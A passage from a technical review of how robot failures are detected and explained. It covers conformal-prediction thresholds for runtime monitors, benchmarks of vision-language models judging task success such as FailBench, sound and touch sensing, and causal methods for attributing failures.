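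Each rollout again contributes a single number, so the same argument about ranks applies. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), which introduced FAIL-Detect, and *SAFE* (2025) both use this method to limit false alarms over the whole rollout. Strictly, the mean and spread should be computed from different rollouts than $\hat{q}$. The FIPER paper sets aside part of its calibration data for the mean, while Zhang and colleagues use the same rollouts for the mean, the spread and $\hat{q}$. A calibration rollout tends to lie slightly closer to a mean it helped to form than a new rollout does, so the real false alarm rate can be a little above the target.

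### What the guarantee leaves out

The 10% limit is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, and they collect only one. With 19 successes, there is a 42% chance that their threshold's actual false alarm rate is above 10%, and an 8% chance that it is above 20%. With 199 successes, a rate above 20% is extremely unlikely. When Farid and colleagues compared conformal prediction with their PAC-Bayes method, conformal prediction met its limit on average, but many of the individual predictors violated it.

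Podolinsky and colleagues report results that look similar. They set thresholds for a 20% false alarm rate in 14 runs. On familiar tasks the rate averaged 19.2%, but only eight of the runs stayed within 20%. Conformal prediction's guarantee allows individual runs to exceed the target, and each run's small test set added some noise, though Podolinsky and colleagues count the result against the method.

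The guarantee is also an average over tasks. If half the calibration set is cup-stacking and half is cloth-folding, the monitor could raise false alarms on 2% of successful stacks and 18% of successful folds and still meet a 10% target. A robot that only folds cloth would then have a false alarm rate nearly twice the target.

The proof doesn't involve failures, so it doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch them. A monitor that scored each rollout at random would keep its false alarm rate to 10% but would also catch only 10% of failures.

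Nor does a low false alarm rate mean that alarms are usually right. Suppose 5% of 1,000 rollouts fail, and the monitor catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successes. It raises 40 true alarms on the 50 failures and 95 false alarms on the 950 successes, so only about 30% of its alarms are right. In general,

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

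where $\pi$ is the share of rollouts that fail, TPR is the share of failures caught and FPR is the false alarm rate. If half the rollouts failed, 89% of the same monitor's alarms would be right. At a 5% failure rate, the false alarm rate would have to drop to about 4% for even half the alarms to be right. Benchmarks tend to use policies that fail often, so an alarm is more likely to be right on a benchmark than on a robot that works well.

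### When conditions change

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists reasons why rollouts on a working robot may not be exchangeable with the calibration set, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operators' behaviour. It also mentions that the data are correlated over time. This is a problem when the correlation is between rollouts, for example when a dirty lens raises the scores for a whole afternoon. Correlation within a rollout is harmless because each rollout contributes one number.

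Tasks missing from both training and calibration break the assumption. On such tasks, Podolinsky and colleagues' thresholds set for a 20% false-alarm rate produced 37.2% on average, and those set for 30% produced 56.9%.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, try to reduce this problem by collecting data under changed conditions in advance. In simulation, they add distracting objects to the scene or reword the instruction without changing its meaning, such as by replacing "pick up" with "grab" or "lift" in "Pick up the black bowl". On a physical arm, they use clutter, different backgrounds and new objects, sometimes with a reworded instruction. The policy attempts the task again under each change, because its actions may change too. For training, they discard rollouts whose movements are nearly identical to ones they already have.

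Rajaprakash and colleagues compared ordinary SAFE with three variants that add these rollouts to the training data for its failure score, to the calibration data for its threshold, or to both. Their simulated test used 2,406 rollouts per policy from LIBERO-Plus, which varies the LIBERO tasks. The table gives F1, which is high only if a monitor catches most failures and most of its alarms are right. Each figure is an average over target false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%.

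| Monitor | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, physical arm | π0-FAST, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every rollout | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFE, changed training data | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| SAFE, changed calibration data | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| SAFE, both changed | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

All the versions with added data did at least as well as SAFE, mostly because of the training data. But with π0 on the physical arm, sounding the alarm on every rollout would have scored higher than any of them. At a 10% target, which is closer to what an operator would tolerate, F1 with π0 on the arm was 0.17 for SAFE and 0.30 with both changes. The calibration data for that test included only 14 successes under ordinary conditions and nine under changed conditions.

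Changing the calibration data looks more effective on a second measure, the area under a curve of failures caught against false alarms. The curve is accumulated as the target false-alarm rate rises, so a score of 0.5 does not mean chance performance, unlike an AUROC of 0.5. On this measure, changing the calibration data brought a statistically significant improvement in all four tests, and changing the training data did so in two. Neither measure shows whether a 10% target produced 10% false alarms, which is what the guarantee is about.

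Calibrating on harder successes can also cause the alarm to miss failures. If successes in a cluttered scene have high scores, they raise the threshold, and more failures stay below it. This may be why F1 for simulated OpenVLA fell from 0.84 to 0.73 at the strictest target (2%) when only the calibration data changed.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also tried adding more variety, with different lighting, different tabletops and instructions in the passive voice, but pooling all of these generally worked less well than the simple distractors and rewordings. They acknowledge that the method does not restore the formal guarantee, and that detection may still get worse under changes they did not include.

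### Does the alarm come when the failure begins?

A monitor can meet its false alarm target and still raise alarms too late, or long before anything has gone wrong. To check the timing, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, annotated 500 LIBERO-10 rollouts for each of three policies frame by frame, marking when the robot first clearly departed from its task and when, if ever, it recovered. Some successful rollouts therefore contain a stretch of failing behaviour. The usual definition counts an alarm during that stretch as false, even though the robot was in trouble.

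FailureSpot needs such labels for only 15% of its training data. It first trains a small network on the policy's hidden states, using rough labels computed from measures of the planned actions, such as how much successive plans disagree and how large the movements are. Ma and colleagues then label the rollouts on which the network is least certain and train it further. With π0, training on the rough labels alone gave an AUROC below 0.50 for telling failing moments from normal ones. Adding labels for randomly chosen rollouts raised it to 0.80, and labeling the least certain rollouts instead raised it to 0.93.

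On new tasks, the AUROC was 0.905 with π0, compared with 0.766 for SAFE. The lead was small with π0-FAST (0.858, compared with 0.839 for a version of Sentinel's consistency score), and SAFE scored slightly higher with OpenVLA.

At the threshold with the best accuracy, FailureSpot's alarms came on average before the average start of the failure. These averages do not show that individual alarms were well timed. If two failures both begin halfway through the rollout, and the alarms come at 10% and 80%, the average alarm is at 45%, slightly before the failures began, even though one alarm came while the robot was doing fine and the other came too late. Ma and colleagues also identified the best threshold from the test results, which an operator cannot do in advance.

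Podolinsky and colleagues measure the share of failed rollouts in which the alarm sounds by the time the failure begins, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score 20% at most. On new tasks from LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark of changed conditions, their monitor, VLA-TuG, scored 39 to 47%, while FailureSpot scored 20 to 26%. However, they rebuilt FailureSpot from its paper because the code was not public, and they used a vision-language model to mark when each failure began.

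VLA-TuG also reads hidden states, but it learns only from the part of a failed rollout before the failure begins. This is meant to stop it from learning to recognise a dropped bowl instead of a grip that is about to slip. Other ways of labelling the rollouts lowered early detection on LIBERO-X by 24 to 50% on average.

### Limiting both kinds of error

Podolinsky and colleagues also replace conformal prediction with Learn then Test, which can limit missed failures as well as false alarms but needs recordings of both successes and failures. The procedure tests a series of candidate thresholds and accepts one only if the data would be very unlikely if the true error rate were above the target. For example, with 80 calibration successes and a 20% target for false alarms, a threshold can pass if it raises alarms on at most six of them, because a true rate of 20% would produce six or fewer only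 0.2% of the time. With a 10% target, it could raise at most one false alarm.

If no threshold passes, the procedure returns none, so engineers learn before deployment that the monitor can't meet their targets. At a 10% target, no threshold passed in any of the 14 runs. At 20%, half the runs produced a threshold, with a guarantee of catching at least 35% of failures by the time those failures began. Whenever the procedure returned a threshold, both targets held on familiar tasks.

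Learn then Test's guarantee does not cover new tasks, but its false alarm rate still met the target in 40 to 86% of the runs that had a threshold. For targets of 15% or more, the constant conformal threshold met the target in at most 21% of runs. Much of this advantage probably comes from Learn then Test's more conservative thresholds. With a 20% target, it gave 15.5% false alarms on new tasks and caught 37.0% of failures in time. With a 10% target, the constant conformal threshold gave 15.6% false alarms and caught 35.3% of failures in time. These averages cover different numbers of runs, but they suggest that engineers could get a similar result by setting a stricter target for conformal prediction.

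Together, the two limits also guarantee a minimum share of correct alarms. For the 20% and 35% targets, that minimum is 71% on LIBERO-X, where more than half of the rollouts failed. If only 5% had failed, the same targets would give a minimum of just 8%.

VLA-TuG also sorts failures into types, such as a failed grasp, the wrong object or no progress. At its first alarm on new LIBERO-X tasks, it chose the right type 20 to 26% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. On new tasks with a physical arm, it was right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest taking its three most likely types and preparing for the most dangerous of them. On new LIBERO-X tasks, those three included the right type 56 to 60% of the time, compared with 43% for guessing.

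### What a mistake costs

Conformal prediction leaves the choice of $\alpha$ to the engineers, and the right choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose every stop costs $C_{\text{stop}}$, whether or not the alarm was right, and always prevents the failure if there was going to be one. A failure that nobody stops costs $C_{\text{miss}}$. Stopping is then worthwhile if

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) > \frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

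In the example with 1,000 rollouts, about 30% of alarms were correct, so the monitor is worth having if a missed failure is more than about 3.4 times as bad as a stop. If a higher threshold cut false alarms to 2% of successes but caught only half the failures, the robot would stop 44 times instead of 135 and miss 25 failures instead of 10. The lower threshold is better only if a missed failure is more than about six times as bad as a stop. A robot that moves plastic cups should probably use the higher threshold, and a robot that moves glassware next to a person should probably use the lower one.

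The main practical attraction of conformal prediction is that it can set a threshold using only successful rollouts. Engineers still need failure data to compare thresholds, because they have to know how many failures each one would catch.

The calculation also assumes that stopping is safe and causes little disruption. A drone that cuts its motors will fall, and a car that halts in a fast lane may be hit from behind. If stopping is worse than the failure, the inequality can never hold, and no threshold makes stopping the right response. The robot then needs another response to the alarm, such as hovering or leaving the lane. That can be dangerous too. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian when it pulled over after a crash. The consequences of stopping can also change within a single task. A robot arm can freeze safely above an empty table, but not while it holds a pan of hot oil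 over somebody's hands.

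## Can a robot tell afterwards whether it failed?

Once an attempt is over, a judge can examine the whole recording and take several seconds to decide whether the robot did what it was instructed to do. In the 96-robot fleet, people made this decision for every attempt. But a single experiment can produce thousands of attempts, so researchers increasingly leave the decision to a VLM.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes four uses for the verdict: as a reward for training a policy, a filter for choosing which recordings enter a training set, a score for ranking policies, or a signal for the robot to try again. Suppose a robot leaves a bowl beside a plate and the VLM decides that the bowl is on the plate. If the verdict is used as a reward, the policy learns to leave bowls beside plates. If it is used as a filter, the failed attempt joins the examples to imitate.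 Used as a score, it makes the policy look better than it is, and used as a retry signal, it lets the robot move on without trying again. Designers usually have their systems treat the verdict as true but rarely test the VLM thoroughly first.

### From recording to verdict

A VLM judge receives the instruction and images of the attempt. The images can be a full video, a few frames, or only the first and last. RoboJev, which Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, built from an existing VLM, takes ten frames from the main camera and the final image from any others. The model computes a score $z_1$ for the answer "true" and $z_0$ for "false", and the program turns these into a probability. Apart from a tiny correction to each score, the formula is

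$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{e^{z_1/T}}{e^{z_0/T} + e^{z_1/T}}$$

where $T$ is a constant that Chen fitted on separate recordings to make the probabilities more realistic. Its value is 0.9, so if "true" scores 2 points more than "false", the probability of success is 0.90.

Other judges write out their reasoning before they answer. This made one judge, Guardian, slightly more accurate, though that doesn't establish that such reasons are true. It also made Guardian about six times slower, at 4.3 seconds per verdict.

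### Manufactured failures

Specialised judges need failures to learn from, but most robot datasets consist mainly of successes. Two research teams therefore manufactured failures from successful attempts.

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, created examples of robot failure in two ways. In a simulator, they changed one step of a successful attempt, for example by leaving the gripper open or moving the wrong object, and ran it again. They couldn't rerun real recordings, so they kept the images and changed the instruction, or replaced the last image with the first so that the robot seemed to have achieved nothing. The resulting dataset has more than 36,000 examples, including flawed plans and failed actions. They used it to fine-tune InternVL3-8B, a general-purpose VLM, to compare images from before and after each step.

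Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *I-FailSense*, paired successful recordings with wrong instructions of the same type as the correct ones, such as a recording of a robot turning a block to the right with an instruction to turn it left. They fine-tuned PaliGemma2, a small VLM, and then trained three classifiers on different layers of its network. Each classifier has one vote and the VLM has two, so the VLM's answer stands unless all three classifiers disagree with it.

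Guardian and I-FailSense both did well on their designers' tests. On finished attempts in three sets of real recordings, Guardian was right 86%, 77% and 85% of the time, compared with 80%, 77% and 79% for GPT-4o. I-FailSense was right 90% of the time on simulated recordings made in the same way as its training data, compared with 47% for PaliGemma2 without the extra training.

I-FailSense also scored 89% on recordings from a different simulator, most of which showed physical mistakes such as failed grasps. However, that test contained only failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored 100%. On real robots, the same version was 56 to 62% accurate and recognised only 29 to 32% of successes, which suggests that it tends to answer "failure" when the images are unfamiliar. Training the classifiers on real recordings instead raised accuracy to 71 to 74%, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL,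 a general-purpose VLM with no training for the task.

Manufactured failures can also contain clues that natural ones lack. If the last image is a copy of the first, a judge can spot the failure by checking whether the two are identical. After a real missed grasp, the arm has usually moved. This may partly explain why Guardian caught 96% of failures in which nothing had changed, but only 61% of those in which the object ended up in the wrong place or state.

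### A test across 14 sources

FailBench, published in September 2026, tests judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. The outcome labels come from those sources. About 75% of the failures happened naturally, while a policy or a human operator was trying to do the task. People staged most of the others or created them after the recording.

Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 VLMs. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, which means roughly one wrong verdict in four. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.75 and GPT-4o scored 0.69. Guardian, the best of the five specialised judges, scored 0.63. I-FailSense scored 0.50, the same as guessing.

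Guardian's scores varied widely around its average. On recordings that its designers had altered in the same way as its training data, it scored 0.85, which matches the published figure. On RH20T, a collection of attempts by human-operated robot arms, it scored 0.51. About half its verdicts on RH20T were therefore wrong, compared with the one in seven that the first score would lead a reader to expect.

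The comparison with each specialist's base model, the general-purpose VLM it was fine-tuned from, is even less flattering. Navasardyan and colleagues gave both models the same instructions and images:

| Specialised judge | Balanced accuracy | Base model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | InternVL3-8B | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.675 |
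| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.555 |
| I-FailSense | 0.503 | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.506 |

All five did worse after fine-tuning, but for Guardian and I-FailSense the difference is too small to draw a conclusion from. FailBench also used the version of I-FailSense trained only in simulation, which had done poorly on real robots in Grislain and colleagues' own tests.

Guardian beat its base model on six of the 13 sources in the average. Two of those six came from Guardian's designers. On the other 11 sources, Guardian averaged 0.596 and its base model 0.639. The designers' two sources are also the only ones that supply just the images from before and after an action, which is the format Guardian was trained on. Its trouble with the other sources may therefore be partly due to the image format, as well as to unfamiliar robots and failures.

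RoboFAC's published accuracy of 80.6% overstates how well it can tell failures from successes. Of the 1,204 attempts in the test set, 960 were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored 79.7%. In a balanced sample from the same source, RoboFAC correctly identified all 30 failures but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

### Pegs, grapes and apples

The hardest source in FailBench was REASSEMBLE, in which people use a robot arm to insert parts into a task board and remove them. No model scored above 0.60 on it in the main comparison, though Gemma reached 0.61 in a repeat run. These scores are close to guessing. A peg that has stopped just short of its final position differs from a fully inserted one by a few dozen pixels. On the easiest source, Gemma scored 0.95.

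Navasardyan and colleagues read some of Gemma's written reasoning to find out what goes wrong. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the bowl stays empty, but Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. In another, some grapes appear to be in the gripper from one camera's view, while two other cameras show them on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered "success". It often noted a doubt and then answered "success" anyway.

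From this they conclude that the models are biased towards success when the evidence is ambiguous. That conclusion is weakly supported, because they read only a small share of one model's errors and followed no fixed procedure. Other results show the opposite bias. RoboFAC and ViFailback almost always answered "failure". In Grislain and colleagues' tests on real recordings, GPT-4o accepted only 12 to 21% of the successes. Qwen2.5-VL accepted about 90% of successes in simulation, along with many failures, but only 48 to 60% of successes on real robots. The direction of the bias seems to depend on both the model and the recordings, so an operator would have to measure it for each new robot.

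Gemma's reasoning was longer when it was wrong (1,868 characters on average) than when it was right (1,464), so it is unlikely that Gemma failed on hard cases because it reasoned too little. More reasoning could still help, because hard cases may cause both the longer reasoning and the errors. To test whether it does, researchers would have to vary the amount of reasoning on the same recordings.

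### Cropping the picture

If the detail that shows whether a robot failed fills only a few dozen pixels, cropping out the rest of the picture might help. Navasardyan and colleagues gave Gemini four frames and the instruction, and asked it to draw a rectangle around the area it needed to see to judge the outcome. They then cropped the video from each fixed camera to that rectangle and asked Gemini for a verdict as before.

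Cropping raised mean balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The gain was largest in SimplerEnv, a simulator in which the important object is often small, where the score rose from 0.693 to 0.800. On the assembly tasks, it rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

Blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well as cropping, and enlarging the cropped area did not help more. The benefit therefore seems to come from removing distractions. Cropping can't add detail that the camera didn't record or reveal the end of a peg hidden inside a hole.

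### The models of late 2026

FailBench doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, but Chen ran two tests on several of them in October. One test used 268 attempts by a low-cost arm called the SO-101. The other used 459 attempts from laboratories and robots not included in RoboJev's robot training. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Judge | SO-101 | Other laboratories and robots |
|---|---|---|
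| GPT-6 Astra | 0.933 | 0.778 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.928 | 0.791 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.919 | 0.739 |
| RoboJev | 0.952 | 0.782 |
| RoboJev's base model | 0.881 | 0.794 |

The SO-101 scores suggest progress. FailBench takes some of its attempts from the same collection, and the best score on these attempts in its main comparison was 0.78. However, the two selections differ, and FailBench's includes tasks for two arms.

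The second column shows no such sign of progress. FailBench also includes 120 attempts from the project that supplied Chen's second test, and the older Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83 on them. Again, the two tests use different selections of attempts. Gemini also received the full video, while Chen gave the newest models only four frames, which can easily miss a brief slip.

Chen's results agree with FailBench's finding about specialisation. Fine-tuning raised RoboJev's score by 7 points on the SO-101, an arm it had trained on, but did not raise it elsewhere. RoboJev and its base model received the same images, so comparing them is fairer than comparing RoboJev with the newest models. Chen had inspected the test sets while developing RoboJev, which may have inflated its scores.

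Some recordings don't show whether the robot succeeded. When one person labelled 200 videos from public robot datasets for Chen, 65 were too unclear to count as either a success or a failure. The newest models were right on 93 to 94% of the other 135, but a robot that needs a yes or no after every attempt can't skip the unclear ones.

### What wrong verdicts do

Wrong verdicts make good and bad policies look more alike. If a policy succeeds at a rate $p$, and the judge is right on a share $a_s$ of successes and $a_f$ of failures, the measured success rate is

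$$\hat{p} = p\,a_s + (1-p)(1-a_f)$$

If 77% of successes and 77% of failures are labelled correctly, a policy that succeeds 40% of the time scores 44.6%, and one that succeeds 60% of the time scores 55.4%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 11, so researchers need more attempts to detect it.

The same judge's errors do more harm when it is used to filter training data. If the policy succeeds in 300 of 1,000 attempts, the judge keeps 231 successes and 161 failures, so about 41% of the "successful" training data shows failed attempts.

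Pacaud and colleagues tested retries directly on a physical robot. A VLM judge checked the robot's plan and each step, and the robot could try again up to three times if the judge reported a failure. Under normal conditions, the robot completed 34 of 60 tasks without a judge, but only 28 with InternVL3-8B as the judge, before any training on failures. When people moved or swapped objects during the task, the robot completed 9 of 60 tasks without a judge and 25 with the same one. A judge that often mistakes success for failure does more harm when most steps succeed, because the robot then repeats work it has already finished.

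With Guardian, the robot completed 44 tasks under normal conditions and 38 with disturbances. So fine-tuning on manufactured failures helped here, even though it gave no overall benefit in FailBench. Guardian also sent its reasoning to the robot's planner, so the improvement may not come from the verdict alone.

The formula for the measured success rate assumes that the judge makes the same errors with every policy, but even much simpler judges often don't. Simulators usually decide success with a checker, a hand-written rule that reads the positions of objects directly. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the checkers for 142 tasks in three benchmarks. They used an AI agent to look for situations where a checker's result might not match the instruction, recreated these in the simulator, and had people confirm the results.

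The checkers that judge whether a robot succeeded had 61 defects in 49 tasks. Forty made a checker accept something that didn't fulfil the instruction, such as lifting a bottle that the robot was supposed to shake. The other 21 made a checker reject a success. Repairing the checkers changed up to 9.1% of the verdicts on a policy.

The checkers' defects affected some policies much more than others. In a bell-pressing task, one checker counted an attempt as a success even if the gripper stopped above the bell without touching it. After the repair, one policy kept all its successes, while another's success rate fell from 95% to 20%. The overall rankings stayed the same because tasks with defective checkers were a small part of each benchmark.

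Researchers also use checkers' verdicts as the "true" outcomes when they test judges and monitors in simulation, so when a VLM disagrees with a checker, the VLM may be right. Song and colleagues did not audit FailBench's two simulated sources, but they cite a manual audit that found bugs in several benchmarks, including LIBERO. Many of the published results on runtime monitors come from LIBERO.

### Sound, touch and force

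A camera may not show whether a peg has reached the bottom of its hole, but the robot might detect a click or a change in resistance. Inceoglu, Aksoy and Sariel (2023), in *Multimodal Detection and Identification of Robot Manipulation Failures*, tested how much adding sound to images helps a robot detect failures. They recorded a two-armed Baxter robot as it pushed, placed, poured and stacked objects, with a colour and depth camera on its head and a microphone on its body. Their network, FINO-Net, processes images and sound separately and then combines the results into a single classification.

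FINO-Net's F1 score was 0.76 with colour images alone, 0.77 with images and depth, 0.66 with sound alone, and 0.87 with all three. Although sound alone gave the lowest score, adding it raised the score far more than adding depth did, presumably because sound captures events that the camera misses, such as an object falling out of view.

The exact size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 324 recordings, and Inceoglu and colleagues set aside a fifth of them for testing. When they varied which frames the network received, the average score was 0.73 without sound and 0.81 with it. The network also trained on the same robot and types of action it was tested on, so its scores are weak evidence of how it would do on another robot, and aren't comparable with FailBench's.

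Sound can also mislead. In a demonstration, the robot successfully put an object into a container, but it made a noise when it knocked against another container on the way. The version of FINO-Net without sound correctly reported a success, but the version with sound reported a failure. Robots also make noise themselves, and many successful actions, such as pouring pasta into a pan, are noisy.

Touch and force sensors should be more useful for assembly because they measure contact directly. A robot could tug gently on a connector to find out whether it has locked. *CoTacWAM* (2026), a system for tasks that involve a lot of contact, uses a separate detector to confirm failures from touch and joint-sensor readings, and the policy then adjusts the robot's movement. FailBench doesn't show how much such signals would improve a verdict, because Navasardyan and colleagues gave every judge only images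 and the instruction, although four of the benchmark's sources include force measurements or sound. The near-chance scores on assembly therefore show the limits of judging by sight, and a judge that also used the force recordings might do much better on the same attempts.

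## How can the cause of a failure be established?

Correctly detecting that a stack of cubes fell over doesn't establish why it fell. Suppose a robot's records show more failures with red cubes than with blue ones. The camera may have trouble with red, or somebody may have been putting the red cubes further from the arm. In the second case, the colour isn't causing the failures, so repainting the cubes won't help. Monitors such as SAFE have the same limitation, because a pattern in a policy's hidden states can precede failures without causing them.

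To establish the cause of a failure, somebody has to intervene, which means deliberately setting one condition and observing what changes. If the robot stacks red and blue cubes at randomly chosen positions, colour is no longer correlated with position. Any difference in success between the colours that persists over many attempts must then come from the colour.

### The nearest success

In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) ran this kind of experiment in simulation. They wanted the robot to give contrastive explanations, which compare a failed attempt with a similar one that would have worked.

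A simulator dropped one 5-centimetre cube onto another 20,000 times. Each time, it randomly chose the cubes' colours, the drop height (up to 10 centimetres) and the upper cube's offset from centre in two directions (up to 3 centimetres each way). From the results, a program learned a causal Bayesian network, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect. The drop height and both offsets had arrows to success, but the colours did not.

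After a failure, the program tries changes to the settings the robot used, smallest first, until it finds a combination with a predicted success probability above 0.8. In one example, the robot had dropped a cube from 8 centimetres and 2 centimetres too far forward, which gave it almost no chance of success. The nearest good settings had a lower drop and a smaller offset, so the explanation was that the robot had dropped the cube from too high and too far forward.

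Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro then had two real robots, a TIAGo and a UR3, attempt 180 stacks each. The network's predicted success probabilities matched the real success rates with an accuracy of 70%, and a second network, for dropping a ball into containers, reached 72%. These figures don't measure how often the explanations were right. The paper gives examples of explanations but doesn't test them against known causes. On the real robots, success began to decline at lower drop heights than in the simulation, so the network could wrongly rule out drop height as the cause of a failure.

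One example shows two further difficulties. A robot had dropped a cube from 5 centimetres and 1.5 centimetres off-centre, and the program's explanation was that the drop was too high. Reducing the offset would also have been enough, but the program reported the height because its search reached that change first. The network had also predicted a 58% chance of success at the original settings. It predicts how stacks usually turn out at those settings, but something else may have gone wrong this time, such as a slight twist of the gripper. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, therefore class the method as predicting the effects of interventions. They distinguish this from counterfactual reasoning, which would establish how this particular attempt would have turned out with different settings.

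### Preventing failures without diagnosing them

The robot can also run the search before it lets go of the cube. In *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022), the program moved the cube to the nearest good settings whenever it predicted a failure. In 40,000 simulated stacks, this cut the failure rate from 74% to 1.9%, preventing 97% of failures. For towers of three cubes on a base, it prevented about 75%.

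Preventing this many failures is poor evidence that the robot diagnoses them well. The three-cube network predicted failure for 98% of the towers, including about 91% of those that would have stood, and its balanced accuracy works out at only 0.55. Moving a cube nearer the centre does little harm to a tower that would have stood anyway, so the robot can prevent most failures by correcting nearly every tower. A network trained only on the first cube, with a twentieth of the data, prevented slightly more failures (78%) than the three-cube network.

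Unlike the smaller network, the larger one can trace a collapse to an earlier action. In a test on a real robot, every cube was 1 centimetre too far to the right of the cube below. Each placement looked fine on its own, but the tower fell in all three attempts when the third cube was added. The network identified the first cube's placement as the cause, and with that cube moved, the tower stood all three times. Since all three cubes were off by the same amount, the network may have selected the first partly because of the order in which it searched.

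Drop height no longer appeared as a cause in this experiment, because most of the simulated drops were now from about 1 centimetre, where small differences in height had no measurable effect. Both networks may be accurate for their own data, but a robot using the second one could never attribute a failure to drop height.

### When either of two faults is enough

The theory of actual causality deals with the causes of a particular event. Like Han and colleagues' method for camera faults, it uses the equations of a structural causal model. A program intervenes on a variable by replacing its equation with a chosen value and recalculating everything that depends on that variable. By a test that courts also use, a condition is a but-for cause if the outcome would not have happened without it.

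The but-for test breaks down when there are two sufficient causes. Suppose a robot aborts its mission if its battery is low or its radio link is lost. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the equation for aborting is

$$A = B \lor R$$

where $B$ is a low battery and $R$ is a lost link. One day both happen. With a full battery the robot would still have aborted because of the radio, and with a working radio it would still have aborted because of the battery. Neither fault is a but-for cause, yet the abort clearly had a cause.

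Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, handles such cases with three conditions. A set of facts $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if:

- both $X = x$ and $\varphi$ really happened;
- the outcome would not have happened if $X$ had had some other value $x'$ while some set of other variables $W$ (possibly empty) kept the values $w$ they actually had;
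- no smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is

$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\, \neg\varphi$$

where $M$ is the model and $u$ is the outside circumstances. Changing the battery alone fails this condition. Holding the radio at its actual value doesn't help, because that value is "lost". Changing both faults prevents the abort, and no smaller change does, so the low battery and the lost link are together the cause. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) applies the definition to a forest fire for which either lightning or a dropped match would have been enough, and gets the same verdict.

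Each fault's degree of responsibility is $1/k$, where $k$ is the smallest number of variables one must change or hold fixed to make the outcome depend on that fault. Here $k$ is 2, so each fault has a responsibility of 1/2. If an overheated motor had also been enough to trigger the abort, each of the three would have a responsibility of 1/3. Earlier versions of the definition, by Halpern and Judea Pearl, count each fault as a cause by itself because they allow one fault to be tested with the other hypothetically removed. Under any of these versions, a technician would conclude that a new battery alone won't get the robot through its mission.

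Holding variables fixed matters when one fault takes effect before the other. Suppose the software checks the battery first and aborts without checking the radio if the battery is low. The model now needs another variable for whether the radio check triggered an abort, and its actual value is "no". If the battery had been full and that variable were held at "no", the robot would have carried on. The low battery is therefore a cause by itself, and the lost radio link is not part of any cause.

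The faults are the same in both models, but the verdicts differ because the second model includes the order of the checks. In *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock accept that one event may be a cause of another in one model but not in a different one. Hitting-set diagnosis lists the combinations of faults that would fit the readings, whereas here the faults are already known.

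### Reproducing a crash or avoiding it

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles. The simulator replaces the model's equations. To find out what would have happened without the second obstacle, the program removes it and reruns the simulation.

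The program looks for a sufficient explanation, a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are removed. Elimelech and colleagues added two rules for cars. The explanation can't include obstacles the car never observed, and the car has to hit the same obstacle as before. Without the second rule, a set of obstacles that caused a different crash could pass as the explanation.

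Checking every subset of obstacles is slow, because each additional obstacle doubles the number of subsets. Elimelech and colleagues therefore first sample random removals to estimate each obstacle's responsibility for the crash. They then put obstacles back in order of responsibility until the crash recurs, and look for a smaller set among those. They tested this on 32 crashes. With 15 obstacles, checking every subset took a median of 1,152 simulation runs, compared with 399 for the guided search with 200 samples. Both found explanations with a median of three obstacles. Skipping the last step reduced the runs to 207, but the explanations then had a median of 7.5 obstacles. With only six obstacles, the guided search took more runs (237) than checking every subset (64).

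A set of obstacles that reproduces a crash may not reveal how to avoid it. A low battery alone reproduces the robot's abort, but preventing the abort also requires fixing the radio. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) therefore introduce necessary explanations in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*. These are minimal sets of obstacles whose removal from the original scene prevents the crash. In one of their examples, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 reproduce the crash, and so do 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent the crash, but removing both 1 and 3 does. In their tests, they didn't let the program remove the obstacle that the car hit, because that would prevent the crash without explaining anything.

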